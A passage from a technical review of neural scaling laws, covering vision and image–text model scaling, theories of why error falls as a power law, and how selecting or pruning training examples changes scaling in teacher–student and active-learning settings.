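The small model also needed nearly 100 times as many images to match the larger one in the 10-shot test. The larger model uses about 49 times as much compute per image, so it needed about half as much compute in total. After fine-tuning, the small model needed only about 20 times as many images to match the larger one, so the larger model used more than twice as much compute.

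Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, looked beyond the number of parameters to the model's shape, meaning its depth, its width and the size of its internal layers. For each of these dimensions, x, they fitted

error = E + A·x^-p + (B·x^q + G)·C^-a_D

With the shape fixed, compute is proportional to data, so the last exponent, estimated at 0.65 ± 0.06, is a data exponent. Halving the excess error would take about 2.9 times as much data, whereas halving the data term in the two fits to the Chinchilla runs would take 6.7 to 11.4 times as much.

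That comparison makes vision scaling look faster than it is, because the exponent of 0.65 describes only how fast one model approaches its own error floor. Lowering that floor takes a larger model, so the compute exponent is smaller, as it is for the Chinchilla law. When x grows at the best rate for the budget, the excess error falls no faster than C^-(a_D·p/(p + q)).

The shape study produced a model with 428 million parameters that trained on 40 billion images and reached 90.3 percent on ImageNet. The earlier model, with 1 billion parameters, had trained on 16 billion images with the same compute and reached 90.2 percent. The smaller model took less compute to run but was slightly worse at marking out the objects in a scene. Under this recipe, a model given ten times the compute should have about 2.5 times the parameters and train on about 4 times the images. For language models, Hoffmann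 and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of 3.2.

Changing the architecture made even less difference. Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision, on about 4 billion labelled images. Loss on held-out images followed a straight line on a log-log plot as compute grew 275-fold. The best network reached 90.4 percent on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute.

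### Vision compared with language

In both vision and language, performance follows a power law in the middle of the curve, model and data need to grow together, and architecture has little effect. Newer work extends the pattern to other visual tasks. *RayDer* (2026), which trains models on video to produce views of a scene from new camera positions, found that power laws generally fitted its results well.

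The exponents are harder to compare, since they describe different measures. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) applied the same fitting methods to both fields in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. Using a formula with a floor, they found exponents close to 1/3 for language models. In one vision experiment, an exponent of 0.24 best fitted the results up to 500 million images, but 0.40 best predicted the error between 1 and 2 billion. Halving the error above the floor takes 18 times the data at 0.24, about 8 times at the language exponent, and under 6 times at 0.40. On this evidence, vision does not clearly scale faster or slower than language.

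### Scaling on different image–text datasets

Training the same model on a different dataset is one way to test whether the choice of data matters. When Zhai and colleagues replaced a 300-million-image version of JFT with a 3-billion-image version, ImageNet accuracy rose by about 1 percent for both small and large models. The gain appeared before the models had finished one pass through the smaller set, so repeated images in that set cannot be the only cause. Because the gain was similar across model sizes, it looks like a shift of the scaling curve.

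Image–text models provide evidence that the slope can change too. OpenAI's CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. It can classify a picture "zero-shot", meaning without training on the test's own labels, by comparing the picture with a description of each category and picking the closest.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained open versions of CLIP on up to 2 billion image–text pairs from LAION, a public web collection. They varied the model, the number of distinct pairs and the length of training, and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget. They compared these models with OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million private pairs.

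| Zero-shot test | Compute exponent, LAION | Compute exponent, OpenAI data | Compute to halve the error, LAION | Compute to halve the error, OpenAI data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.16 | 545 times | 76 times |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.24 | 207 times | 18 times |
| Matching captions and pictures, COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 | 5,800 times | 1 million times |
| Matching captions and pictures, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 | 38 times | 1,000 times |

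OpenAI's data gave the steeper curve for classification, while LAION gave the steeper curve for retrieval (matching captions and pictures). The models had the same architectures and similar training recipes. The main remaining difference was batch size, which Cherti and colleagues varied and found to have little effect. They attribute the result to how each dataset was assembled. OpenAI's selection may have resembled ImageNet, whereas LAION's makers kept pairs that an existing CLIP model rated as good matches, which may have suited retrieval.

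If this explanation is right, selecting data can change the exponent, but the evidence is thin. The OpenAI curve is fitted to three models, all trained on the same 400 million pairs, whereas LAION's models also gain from larger datasets. The fits have no floor, so two datasets with the same true exponent but different floors could produce different slopes. Comparing models of a single size would also have misrepresented the difference. LAION's version of OpenAI's largest model, trained on 2 billion pairs, scored 75.2 percent on ImageNet and 71.1 percent on COCO retrieval, while OpenAI's scored 75.5 and 61.1 percent.

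### Rare concepts

Web collections contain far more pictures of some things than of others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for model performance. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted the image–text pairs that matched each one in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. A pair counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and a tagging model found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including 10 versions of CLIP.

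Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, f:

accuracy = u + v·log10(f)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same v points of accuracy. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 takes 900 new ones, and the next equal gain takes 9,000. This linear trend cannot continue forever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but it is compatible with a power law in the error, because a power law with a small exponent is almost straight over a limited range when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

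The pattern held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pairs, out of 200 million, that were most similar to the test sets. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts. Neither check rules out that rare concepts are harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, one of the study's examples, may be difficult to tell from other snakes however many pictures of wormsnakes a model has seen. The study compares concepts that differ in frequency and does not train the same model on more or fewer pictures of one concept.

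Over two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies, and the frequencies were strongly correlated across datasets even though the datasets were collected in different ways. On a new test of the 290 rarest concepts, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but the gap was smaller for the most capable models.

Under uniform sampling, these rare concepts take a lot of data to learn. If one pair in a million shows a wormsnake, 400 million pairs contain about 400 examples, and getting 4,000 takes 4 billion pairs. Someone who could pick out the right pictures would need to train on only 3,600 more, though they would still have to find them in a raw pool of billions. With selection, each concept would still follow the tenfold rule, but the model would not have to train on everything else. Some theorists derive the whole power law from such heavy-tailed data.

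### A hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested what more distinct data adds when compute is held fixed. They collected 100 billion image–text pairs from the web, removed only harmful material, private material and images that also appeared in the test sets, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, which meant 100 passes over the 1 billion subset, 10 over the 10 billion subset or one over the full set. The table gives error rates for their largest model.

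| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding a picture's caption, COCO | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Country of origin, GeoDE | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Place of origin, Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Going from 10 to 100 billion image–text pairs made no significant difference on the standard benchmarks, which mostly show Western scenes. It helped significantly on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognizing where a picture of a household came from, and it helped more with languages that are rare on the web than with common ones. This would be expected if 10 billion pairs already contain plenty of examples of common things. Wang and colleagues also found a weak tendency for gains to be larger where performance was low to begin with, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the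 contrast.

They also fitted a power law with a floor to each model's progress during training. For ImageNet, the estimated floor fell from 26.7 to 24.5 and then 23.3 percent as the number of distinct pairs grew, while the exponent rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and then fell to 0.52. The exponents show no clear trend, so the benefit of more distinct pairs appears mainly as a lower floor.

Two further experiments changed which pairs the models saw. In the first, Wang and colleagues raised the share of each of seven rare languages to 1 percent. Telugu had made up 0.036 percent of the collection, so a model now saw about 28 times as many Telugu examples in the same training run. Under uniform sampling, it would have needed a run 28 times as long to see that many. Results in the rare languages improved considerably, but those in the common ones declined slightly.

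In the second, they used a CLIP model to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. The selected pairs gave better results on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet but worse results on the tests of cultural diversity.

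## Theories of why uniform sampling gives a power law

In the simplest theory of scaling laws, uniform sampling takes a long time to draw any particular rare example, so a corpus with many rare examples can make error fall as a power law with a small exponent. Other theories attribute the power law to the geometry of the data, correlations in text or the mathematics of training. The theories differ on how much could be gained by sampling better.

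### Hutter's model

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner that could produce such a curve. The data comes from an infinite list of items, each with one correct label. Item i comes up with a fixed probability θ_i, regardless of what came up before. The learner memorises the label of each item it sees but never generalises from one item to another, so it later answers correctly only on items it has seen.

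After D draws, the probability that item i has not yet come up is (1 − θ_i)^D. The learner makes an error on item i if the item is still missing and then comes up next, which has probability θ_i. Adding over all items gives the expected error:

error = Σ θ_i(1 − θ_i)^D

An item's contribution to this sum depends on Dθ_i, the number of times it is expected to have been seen. If that number is large, (1 − θ_i)^D is almost zero and the item adds almost nothing. If it is far below one, the factor is almost one and the item adds nearly its full frequency. The error is therefore roughly the combined frequency of all items rarer than one in D.

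Now suppose the frequencies have a heavy tail, so that θ_i = c·i^-(1+s), where i is the item's rank and s is the tail index. The smaller s is, the more of the total probability belongs to rare items. The boundary between seen and unseen items lies near the rank k at which c·k^-(1+s) = 1/D, so

k = (cD)^(1/(1+s))

The combined frequency of the items beyond rank k is about (c/s)·k^-s. Substituting for k gives

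error ∝ D^-(s/(1+s))

The data exponent a_D is s/(1+s), which is always below 1 and is close to s when s is small. Common items keep coming up after the learner already knows them, while an item with a frequency of one in a million takes about a million draws to appear.

At s = 0.1 the exponent is 0.1/1.1, or 0.091, and Hutter's more exact calculation gives an error of about 1.18·D^-0.091. The most common item accounts for 6.7 percent of draws.

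| Examples drawn | Error | Appearances of the most common item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 63% | 67 |
| 1 million | 34% | 67 thousand |
| 1 billion | 18% | 67 million |
| 1 trillion | 9.5% | 67 billion |

Halving the error takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data. The combined frequency of the missing items falls only as k^-0.1, so the learner has to know 1,024 times as many items. The rarest of these are 2,048 times rarer than the rarest items it knew before, so it needs proportionally more data to learn them.

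In this model, the error rate is also the probability that the next training example contains anything new, so uniform sampling wastes a larger share of its draws as the learner improves. About a third of draws teach the learner something after a million examples, but fewer than a tenth do after a trillion.

But uniform sampling produces a small exponent only when the item frequencies have a heavy tail. Hutter also considered m equally common items, for which the error after D draws is (1 − 1/m)^D. This error falls exponentially, so with 1,000 items it halves every 693 draws. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls roughly as 1/D.

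Noisy labels and the need for repeated examples both leave the exponent unchanged. Hutter found that noisy labels add a separate term, which falls as 1/D for squared loss. This term replaces the exponential decline when items are equally common, but it soon becomes negligible when the distribution has a heavy tail and the exponent is small. *Effective Frontiers* covers the case where a model must see a pattern m times to learn it. The boundary then moves from a frequency of 1/D to about m/D, which multiplies the data needed by a constant factor at every scale.

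The items cannot simply be words, because a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 over its rank, which makes both s and the predicted exponent close to 0. Hutter's formula gives Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.285 if s is about 0.40, and the refitted exponent of 0.366 if s is about 0.58. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but thinks it captures at least one true reason for the observed laws.

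### Skills in order of frequency

Neural networks do generalise, so if the theory applies to them, its items must be broader than single examples. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the items are skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a particular fact or adding two numbers. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it acquires the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which text requires each skill follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

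If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^-s. If every skill needs the same number of examples, Hutter's argument applies and the data exponent is s/(1+s). At s = 0.1, halving the excess loss takes 1,024 times the parameters and 2,048 times the data. Since C = 6ND, that is about 2 million times the compute.

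Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input had a marker for its subtask, followed by 100 random bits. The network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, different for each subtask, was odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with s = 0.4. Accuracy on each subtask rose from chance rather abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over all subtasks gave a smooth curve. Its slopes were close to the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. This shows that the mechanism works in a network when the data has the assumed structure.

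The evidence from language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill. For most, it improved at several sizes, which would mean that predicting one token usually draws on many skills. They also grouped tokens automatically into candidate skills and found, tentatively, that the group frequencies followed a power law consistent with the models' parameter exponent. But they estimated that exponent, 0.083, without subtracting a floor from the loss, and this omission cuts the estimate nearly in half.

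The theory can also be tested without a list of skills. Since a_N = s and a_D = s/(1+s), the data exponent should equal a_N/(1 + a_N), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent a_N. Three published fits give larger data exponents than this formula predicts. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. The two Chinchilla fits imply about 0.25 and 0.26, but the measured values are 0.285 and 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill model usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps as well.

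The heavy-tail idea has been more successful at explaining scaling with model size. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved the mathematics of a toy language model that predicts each token from the one before it and has limited width to represent the vocabulary. When token frequencies follow a power law, the model's loss also falls as a power law in width. Experiments on Wikipedia and web text closely matched the predicted curves.

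### The dimension of the data

In Hutter's model, a learner gains nothing from having seen a similar item. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, built their theory on similarity instead. They treat each example as a point in space and assume that the points lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, once a network has picked out the relevant features. This manifold has d dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels or tokens in the input.

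A network with N parameters in effect divides the surface into about N regions and fits a simple function in each. Regions of side h number about h^-d, so h ∝ N^(-1/d). A straight-line fit to a smooth curve is off by an amount proportional to h², and squared error and cross-entropy both grow with the square of that. The excess loss is therefore proportional to h⁴, which gives

a_N = 4/d

Halving the excess loss takes 2^(d/4) times the parameters, which is 4 times for d = 8 and 1,024 times for d = 40. High-dimensional data needs a larger increase because a small improvement in resolution requires many more regions.

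Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. They assumed that training examples are sampled uniformly from the surface, so the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(-1/d), and the data exponent is again proportional to 1/d. They also identified a regime in which a model of fixed size already has plenty of data. The remaining error in this regime comes from chance variation in which examples were sampled, and it falls as 1/D whatever the data looks like.

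The dimension theory worked well where researchers controlled the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan trained small "student" networks to learn functions produced by random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents were close to the predicted 4/d. The theory matched GPT-type language models poorly. Their parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only a minimum for the exponent, but it makes that minimum nearly useless. At d = 90, halving the loss could take up to 6 million times the parameters, compared with about 9,000 times at the measured exponent. The later Chinchilla exponent of about 0.34 would correspond to a dimension of only 12.

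Bahri and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between dimension and exponent for image classifiers on standard datasets. Merging categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but using different images or adding noise to them changed the exponents considerably. The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels.

### The spectrum of the data

A related approach replaces the dimension with the data's spectrum. One can break down the variation among examples into independent directions and rank these by variance, the amount of variation along each. Bahri and colleagues showed that for linear models, a power law in these variances leads to a power law in the loss. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, give a general formula. If the variance of direction i falls as i^-b, with b above 1, then

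a_D = 2t/(2t + 1/b)

where t measures how far the function to be learned depends on the high-variance directions. (The paper prints the decline as i^(-1/b), but its derivation needs i^-b.) Bi and Calhoun call 1/b the redundancy of the data. The name is confusing, since one would normally call data redundant if it varied along only a few directions, and here that means a low value of 1/b.

With t = 0.2, for example, raising b from just above 1 to 2 raises the exponent from 0.29 to 0.44, so halving the excess loss takes about 5 times as much data instead of 11 times. The formula cannot give an exponent below 2t/(2t + 1), so the very small exponents measured in language would need a small t as well as a flat spectrum.

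Bi and Calhoun present their result as an explanation of scaling laws in general, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. They derive the result for kernel regression, a method that works with fixed features, and check it on simulated data. When they extend it to transformers, they assume the spectrum has the required shape. Testing the explanation would require measuring b and t for a real corpus and predicting the exponent from them.

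### Predicting exponents from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a different theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from the distance between related tokens. A model can use a token far back in the text only if it has seen enough data to distinguish a real connection from a coincidence, so more data lets it use more distant tokens.

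The theory uses two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which is fitted as n^-β. The second is how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks with more preceding text. The part of that uncertainty that more context can remove falls as n^-γ, where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen.

With D tokens of training data, chance correlations have a size of about D^(-1/2). A real correlation stands out only if n^-β is larger than that, so the model can look back about

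n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the model quickly learns to use everything within this range. Its excess loss is then the uncertainty that only more distant text could remove, which is proportional to n* raised to the power −γ, so

a_D = γ/(2β)

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Data to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times |
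| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on subsets of different sizes. The losses fell at about the predicted rates, and they had not adjusted any constant to get this match. In a more demanding check, they compared the loss curves for each context length. The curves looked different, but they nearly coincided after rescaling by the two measured exponents, as the theory requires.

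This is the best quantitative success of any of these theories, but it covers a narrow range. Even with the largest datasets tested, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current systems train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time. The value of γ is also less independent of the experiment than β, because nobody can count every possible passage of text. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of their best trained models, though several architectures gave similar values. Their rescaling leaves out the loss floor, so their exponents are hard to compare with Chinchilla's. Liu and Gore suggest that the theory describes an early stage of training, after which the loss falls faster, with an exponent near 1/3.

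Still, the result weakens the case that rare items are the whole explanation. The theory uses power laws in the data, but they concern distance within a text, and the formula does not include the frequency of rare items.

### Power laws from random graphs

Most theories derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the data. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as a leading hypothesis. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the data is necessary by using data without one.

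They built a random graph of about 8,000 points, joining each pair with the same small probability, and generated sequences by walking along randomly chosen links. All the points and links come up about equally often. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point in the walk. Its excess loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.75. An exponential curve fitted to the same losses had more than 20 times the squared error of the power law.

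They then made the data gradually more like language. The bigram data in the table comes from a generator that picks each token based only on the previous one, with probabilities taken from real text.

| Training data | Data exponent | Data to halve the excess loss | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 points | 0.68 | 2.8 times | 0.67 |
| Random graph, 8,000 points | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.03 |
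| Language bigrams | 0.55 | 3.6 times | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 4.4 times | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 4.5 times | 0.50 |
| Natural text | about 0.5 | about 4 times | about 0.5 |

The experiment shows that a power law in the loss can arise without a power law in the data. It is much weaker evidence against the heavy-tail account of small exponents. Because the next step of a random walk is uncertain, a learner has to estimate probabilities, and just counting how often each link occurs gives an error that falls as 1/D. Hutter's model with noisy labels and equally common items gives the same result, so an exponent near 1 needs no special explanation. The slower improvement in language does need one. Halving the excess loss there takes 7 or 11 times the data, or far more in some experiments, and random graphs do not reproduce that.

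Two results count against a simple heavy-tail explanation. First, the transformer learned more slowly than counting would, with a data exponent of 0.75 instead of 1, even though nothing in the data was rare. Part of the slowness must therefore come from the network or its training. Second, Barkeshli and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the plain random graph with one in which a few points have very many links and the frequencies follow power laws. But the heavy-tail explanation correctly predicts that the data exponent should be lower for language bigrams, whose frequencies are very uneven. It fell from 0.75 to 0.55.

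The softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, may be one source of slow learning within the network. To give one option a probability near 1, the network has to produce large scores. Let k be their typical size. As k grows, the top probability stays well below 1 only where the two best options nearly tie. The share of such cases shrinks as 1/k, and so does the loss. Training increases k at a rate given by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/k². So k³ grows in proportion to training time, and the loss falls as time to the power −1/3, which means that halving it takes 8 times as many steps.

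*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) shows in toy models that a single softmax anywhere in the network is enough to cause this slowdown. In the Pythia models, the paper finds that scores grow as predicted in some attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, but not in the final layer, which chooses the next token. Liu and Gore point out that the two estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. Since measured exponents for language range from below 0.1 to about 0.5, depending on the setup and the fit, agreement with any one of them is weak evidence. The growth of the scores is better evidence, because the other theories do not predict it.

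### How much of the slowness comes from the sampling

If uniform sampling causes the slow returns, drawing examples differently from the same data should give a larger exponent. The heavy-tail account allows this up to a point. In Zhao and Ren's model, pattern i appears in training with frequency proportional to i^-w and causes loss proportional to i^-v until the model learns it. The data exponent is then (v − 1)/w, which reduces to Hutter's result when v and w are both 1 + s.

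The choice of training examples can change w but not v, which depends on the test. Because the frequencies of infinitely many patterns must add up to 1, w must stay above 1, so the exponent can approach s but not exceed it. At that limit, with s = 0.1, the exponent would rise from 0.091 to 0.1, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data instead of 2,048. For any s, the saving is a factor of 2 per halving, or about a thousandfold over ten halvings. When s is small, though, most of the data would still be needed because there are so many rare things to learn.

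According to the dimension theory, random sampling is worse than even spacing by only a constant factor. Even in a perfect grid, the gaps between D training points would shrink as D^(-1/d), because halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many points. Choosing which examples to train on could help more if the difficult ones lay in a small part of the space, such as the border between two categories.

Under Bi and Calhoun's formula, selection could raise the exponent by making the spectrum steeper. Mild reweighting would not do this. If no example becomes more than ten times as likely or less than a tenth as likely as before, the variances change by at most a factor of ten and decline at the same rate. Discarding some examples entirely could change the rate.

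The softmax account gives the least support to the claim that uniform sampling gives a power law, because the exponent stays at 1/3 however the examples are chosen, as long as some near ties remain. Liu and Gore think reusing data for more training steps may work about as well as finding new data.

Cagnetta and colleagues' results show that the exponent can depend on the kind of text. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on Wikipedia. But they tested each model on the same kind of text it was trained on, so the faster progress on TinyStories does not mean that better-chosen text would speed up learning about Wikipedia. Testing that would require changing how often patterns appear in training while keeping the test fixed. The advantage of better-chosen text should grow with scale under the heavy-tail account but level off at a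 constant factor under the softmax account.

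## What theory predicts when training examples are chosen

In the simplest theories, choosing training examples under ideal conditions can make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples, rather than just lowering the coefficient of a power law. Each halving of the error then requires adding a fixed number of examples, instead of multiplying the size of the training set by a fixed factor. But this requires a very accurate score for every example and a raw pool that grows much faster than the training set. When the work of searching that pool is also counted, most of the gain shrinks to a constant factor.

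### A teacher and a student

Sorscher and colleagues derived the exponential result for the perceptron, one of the oldest machine-learning models. A perceptron multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. The weights define a direction in N-dimensional space, and the boundary between yes and no is the flat surface at right angles to that direction.

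One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed random weights and labels the examples. Another, the student, is trained on the labelled examples to recover the teacher's weights. The inputs are random and spread evenly in all directions. Student and teacher disagree only on examples that lie between their decision boundaries, so the student's error rate is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. For example, an angle of 18 degrees gives an error rate of 10 percent.

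With many randomly drawn examples, the error is proportional to N/D. The exponent is 1, so halving the error takes only twice the data, much less than in the language experiments. Even so, random sampling becomes more wasteful as the student improves. An example helps mainly if it falls in or near the region where student and teacher disagree, and the share of random examples in that region is about equal to the error, ε. Suppose each useful example lowers ε by a fraction of roughly 1/N. An average random example then lowers it by about ε × ε/N, which gives

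dε/dD ≈ −ε²/N, so ε ∝ N/D

If every example were useful, one factor of ε would drop out:

dε/dD ≈ −ε/N, so ε ∝ e^(−D/N)

This argument is rough, but Sorscher and colleagues did the full calculation with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and it closely matched simulations with 200 inputs. They also calculated how much each new example narrows down the set of students that fit all the labels so far. This amount shrinks as N/D for random examples but approaches 1 nat per example for the best-chosen ones. That is more than the 0.69 nats a yes-or-no label can carry at most by itself, which is possible because the selection uses knowledge of the teacher's boundary.

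### How much to discard

Their pruning method first trains a "probe" student briefly on the raw pool. It then measures each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's decision boundary, and keeps the hardest examples, the fraction f with the smallest margins. A new student then trains from scratch on the kept examples.

If the probe points in exactly the teacher's direction and f stays the same as the pool grows, the error falls exponentially at first but then settles into a power law with the old exponent of 1. The kept examples form a band around the boundary, and once the region of disagreement is much narrower than that band, most of them are as uninformative as the discarded ones. With f at 20 percent, the student should then do about as well with a fifth of the examples as one trained on the whole pool. This fivefold reduction is the same at every scale, so it shifts the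 curve without making it steeper.

The error keeps falling exponentially only if f shrinks as the pool grows, so that the band narrows along with the error. A band of width ε holds a share of the pool proportional to ε, so halving the error still requires a pool at least twice as large. By the rough formula above, reducing the error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes only about 2.3 more training examples per parameter, but the pool must be at least ten times as large.

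The same paper considers an extreme case in which the pool is infinite and examples can be picked at exactly the best margin. The student would then match the teacher perfectly after training on any number of examples, however small. Sorscher and colleagues say this has no practical consequence. They also report exponential reductions in compute for the perceptron, but they measured the time it took to train the final student, which depends on the number of kept examples and leaves out the compute needed to score the pool.

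### Imperfect scores

A perfect probe already has the teacher's weights, so there would be no reason to train a student. Sorscher and colleagues therefore also studied probes that point at a small angle θ to the teacher. The examples that such a probe scores as hardest lie close to its own boundary. However few of them one keeps, their typical distance from the teacher's boundary stays at about sin θ, compared with 1 for the whole pool. Once the band of kept examples around the probe's boundary is narrower than sin θ, discarding more examples no longer helps, and the exponential decline in error gives way to a power law.

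| Angle between probe and teacher | Probe's own error | Smallest useful fraction of the pool | Lasting saving in training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.6% | about 2.4% | about 40 times |
| 10° | 5.6% | 24% | about 4 times |
| 20° | 11.1% | 46% | about 2 times |

The paper gives the fractions for 10° and 20°, and the one for 1° follows from its formula. The last column is an estimate that assumes the final power law is about as high as it would be for a perfect probe keeping the same fraction.

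A probe that classifies 94 percent of examples correctly therefore gives a lasting saving of only about a factor of four. The smallest useful fraction is roughly proportional to the angle, so doubling the saving requires a probe with half the error. Because a fixed scoring method eventually gives only a constant factor, an exponential gain requires a scorer that keeps improving as the pool grows.

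### Easy examples and wrong labels

Hard examples are the best choice only when data is plentiful. With few examples per parameter, a student trained on the hardest examples does worse than one trained on random examples, and the easiest examples work better. Very easy examples lie far out along the teacher's direction, so even a few are enough to estimate that direction roughly. Hard examples lie almost at right angles to it and mainly help refine the estimate. In the calculation, as the number of examples per parameter grows, the best choice shifts gradually from large-margin (easy) examples to small-margin (hard) ones.

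Label accuracy also affects which examples are best to keep. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, studied a linear classifier trained on labels from an imperfect generator, where a separate scorer selects which examples to keep. They proved that, with plenty of data and an accurate scorer, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the generator is accurate and the easiest if it is not.

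An imperfect generator mislabels the examples that fall between its own boundary and the true one. If its boundary is 10 degrees off, it mislabels about 6 percent of all examples but close to half of those right at the true boundary. Keeping only the hardest examples, which lie near the boundary, would therefore leave a training set with many wrong labels.

Dohmatob and colleagues also compared small and large datasets with accurate and inaccurate labels. Keeping only hard examples beat training on the full dataset when the dataset was large and the labels were accurate. In the other three cases, training on the full dataset gave the lowest error. On ImageNet, where a trained model supplied both the labels and the scores, the best strategy changed as the theory predicts. Easy examples worked better when that model was trained on 160,000 images, and hard examples worked better when it was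 trained on 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the same theory to explain conflicting results on training language models to solve math problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples solved 56.7 percent of the problems, while one trained on the full set of 59,000 they were chosen from solved 53.3 percent. But on the hardest questions, a model trained on 1,000 examples scored 28.4 percent, while one trained on a million scored 64.9 percent. They suggest that the original model was already good at typical questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine it, but that it was weak on the hardest questions and needed more data.

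This is plausible, but these results don't test it. The training sets for the hardest questions came from different sources, and training on 10,000 examples from one source worked better than training on 114,000 from another. The setup also matches the theory only loosely. In the theory, the generator supplies the labels. Dohmatob and colleagues treat the original model as the generator, but they say elsewhere that a larger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, writes the solutions in this kind of training.

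### Active learning

Active learning is an older theory about a closely related problem. The learner has plenty of unlabelled examples, but each label takes effort to obtain, so it chooses which examples to have labelled. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gives the standard example. Points lie on a line, and every point above an unknown cutoff has the label "yes". If the labelled points are chosen at random, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε labels. A learner that chooses its own points can request the label of the middle point, discard the half that cannot contain the cutoff, and repeat. This takes only about log₂(1/ε) labels, so an error of one in a million takes about 20 labels instead of about a million.

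The learner still needs about a million unlabelled points, because with fewer, neighbouring points would be too far apart to locate the cutoff precisely enough. In 1994, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a strategy in which the learner goes through the points in random order and requests a label only if the earlier labels don't already determine it. After k points, the cutoff lies in a gap that averages about 2/(k + 1) of the line's length, which is also the chance that the next point needs a label. Over a million points, these chances add up to about 28 labels, which locate the cutoff as precisely as labelling every point would. The saving in labels is exponential, but the error falls with the number of points examined at the same rate as before.

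In many problems the learner can infer less from each answer. Suppose the points labelled "yes" form one short interval on the line. Until the learner queries a point inside it, each "no" rules out very little, so finding an interval of length ε takes about 1/ε labels, roughly as many as with random sampling.

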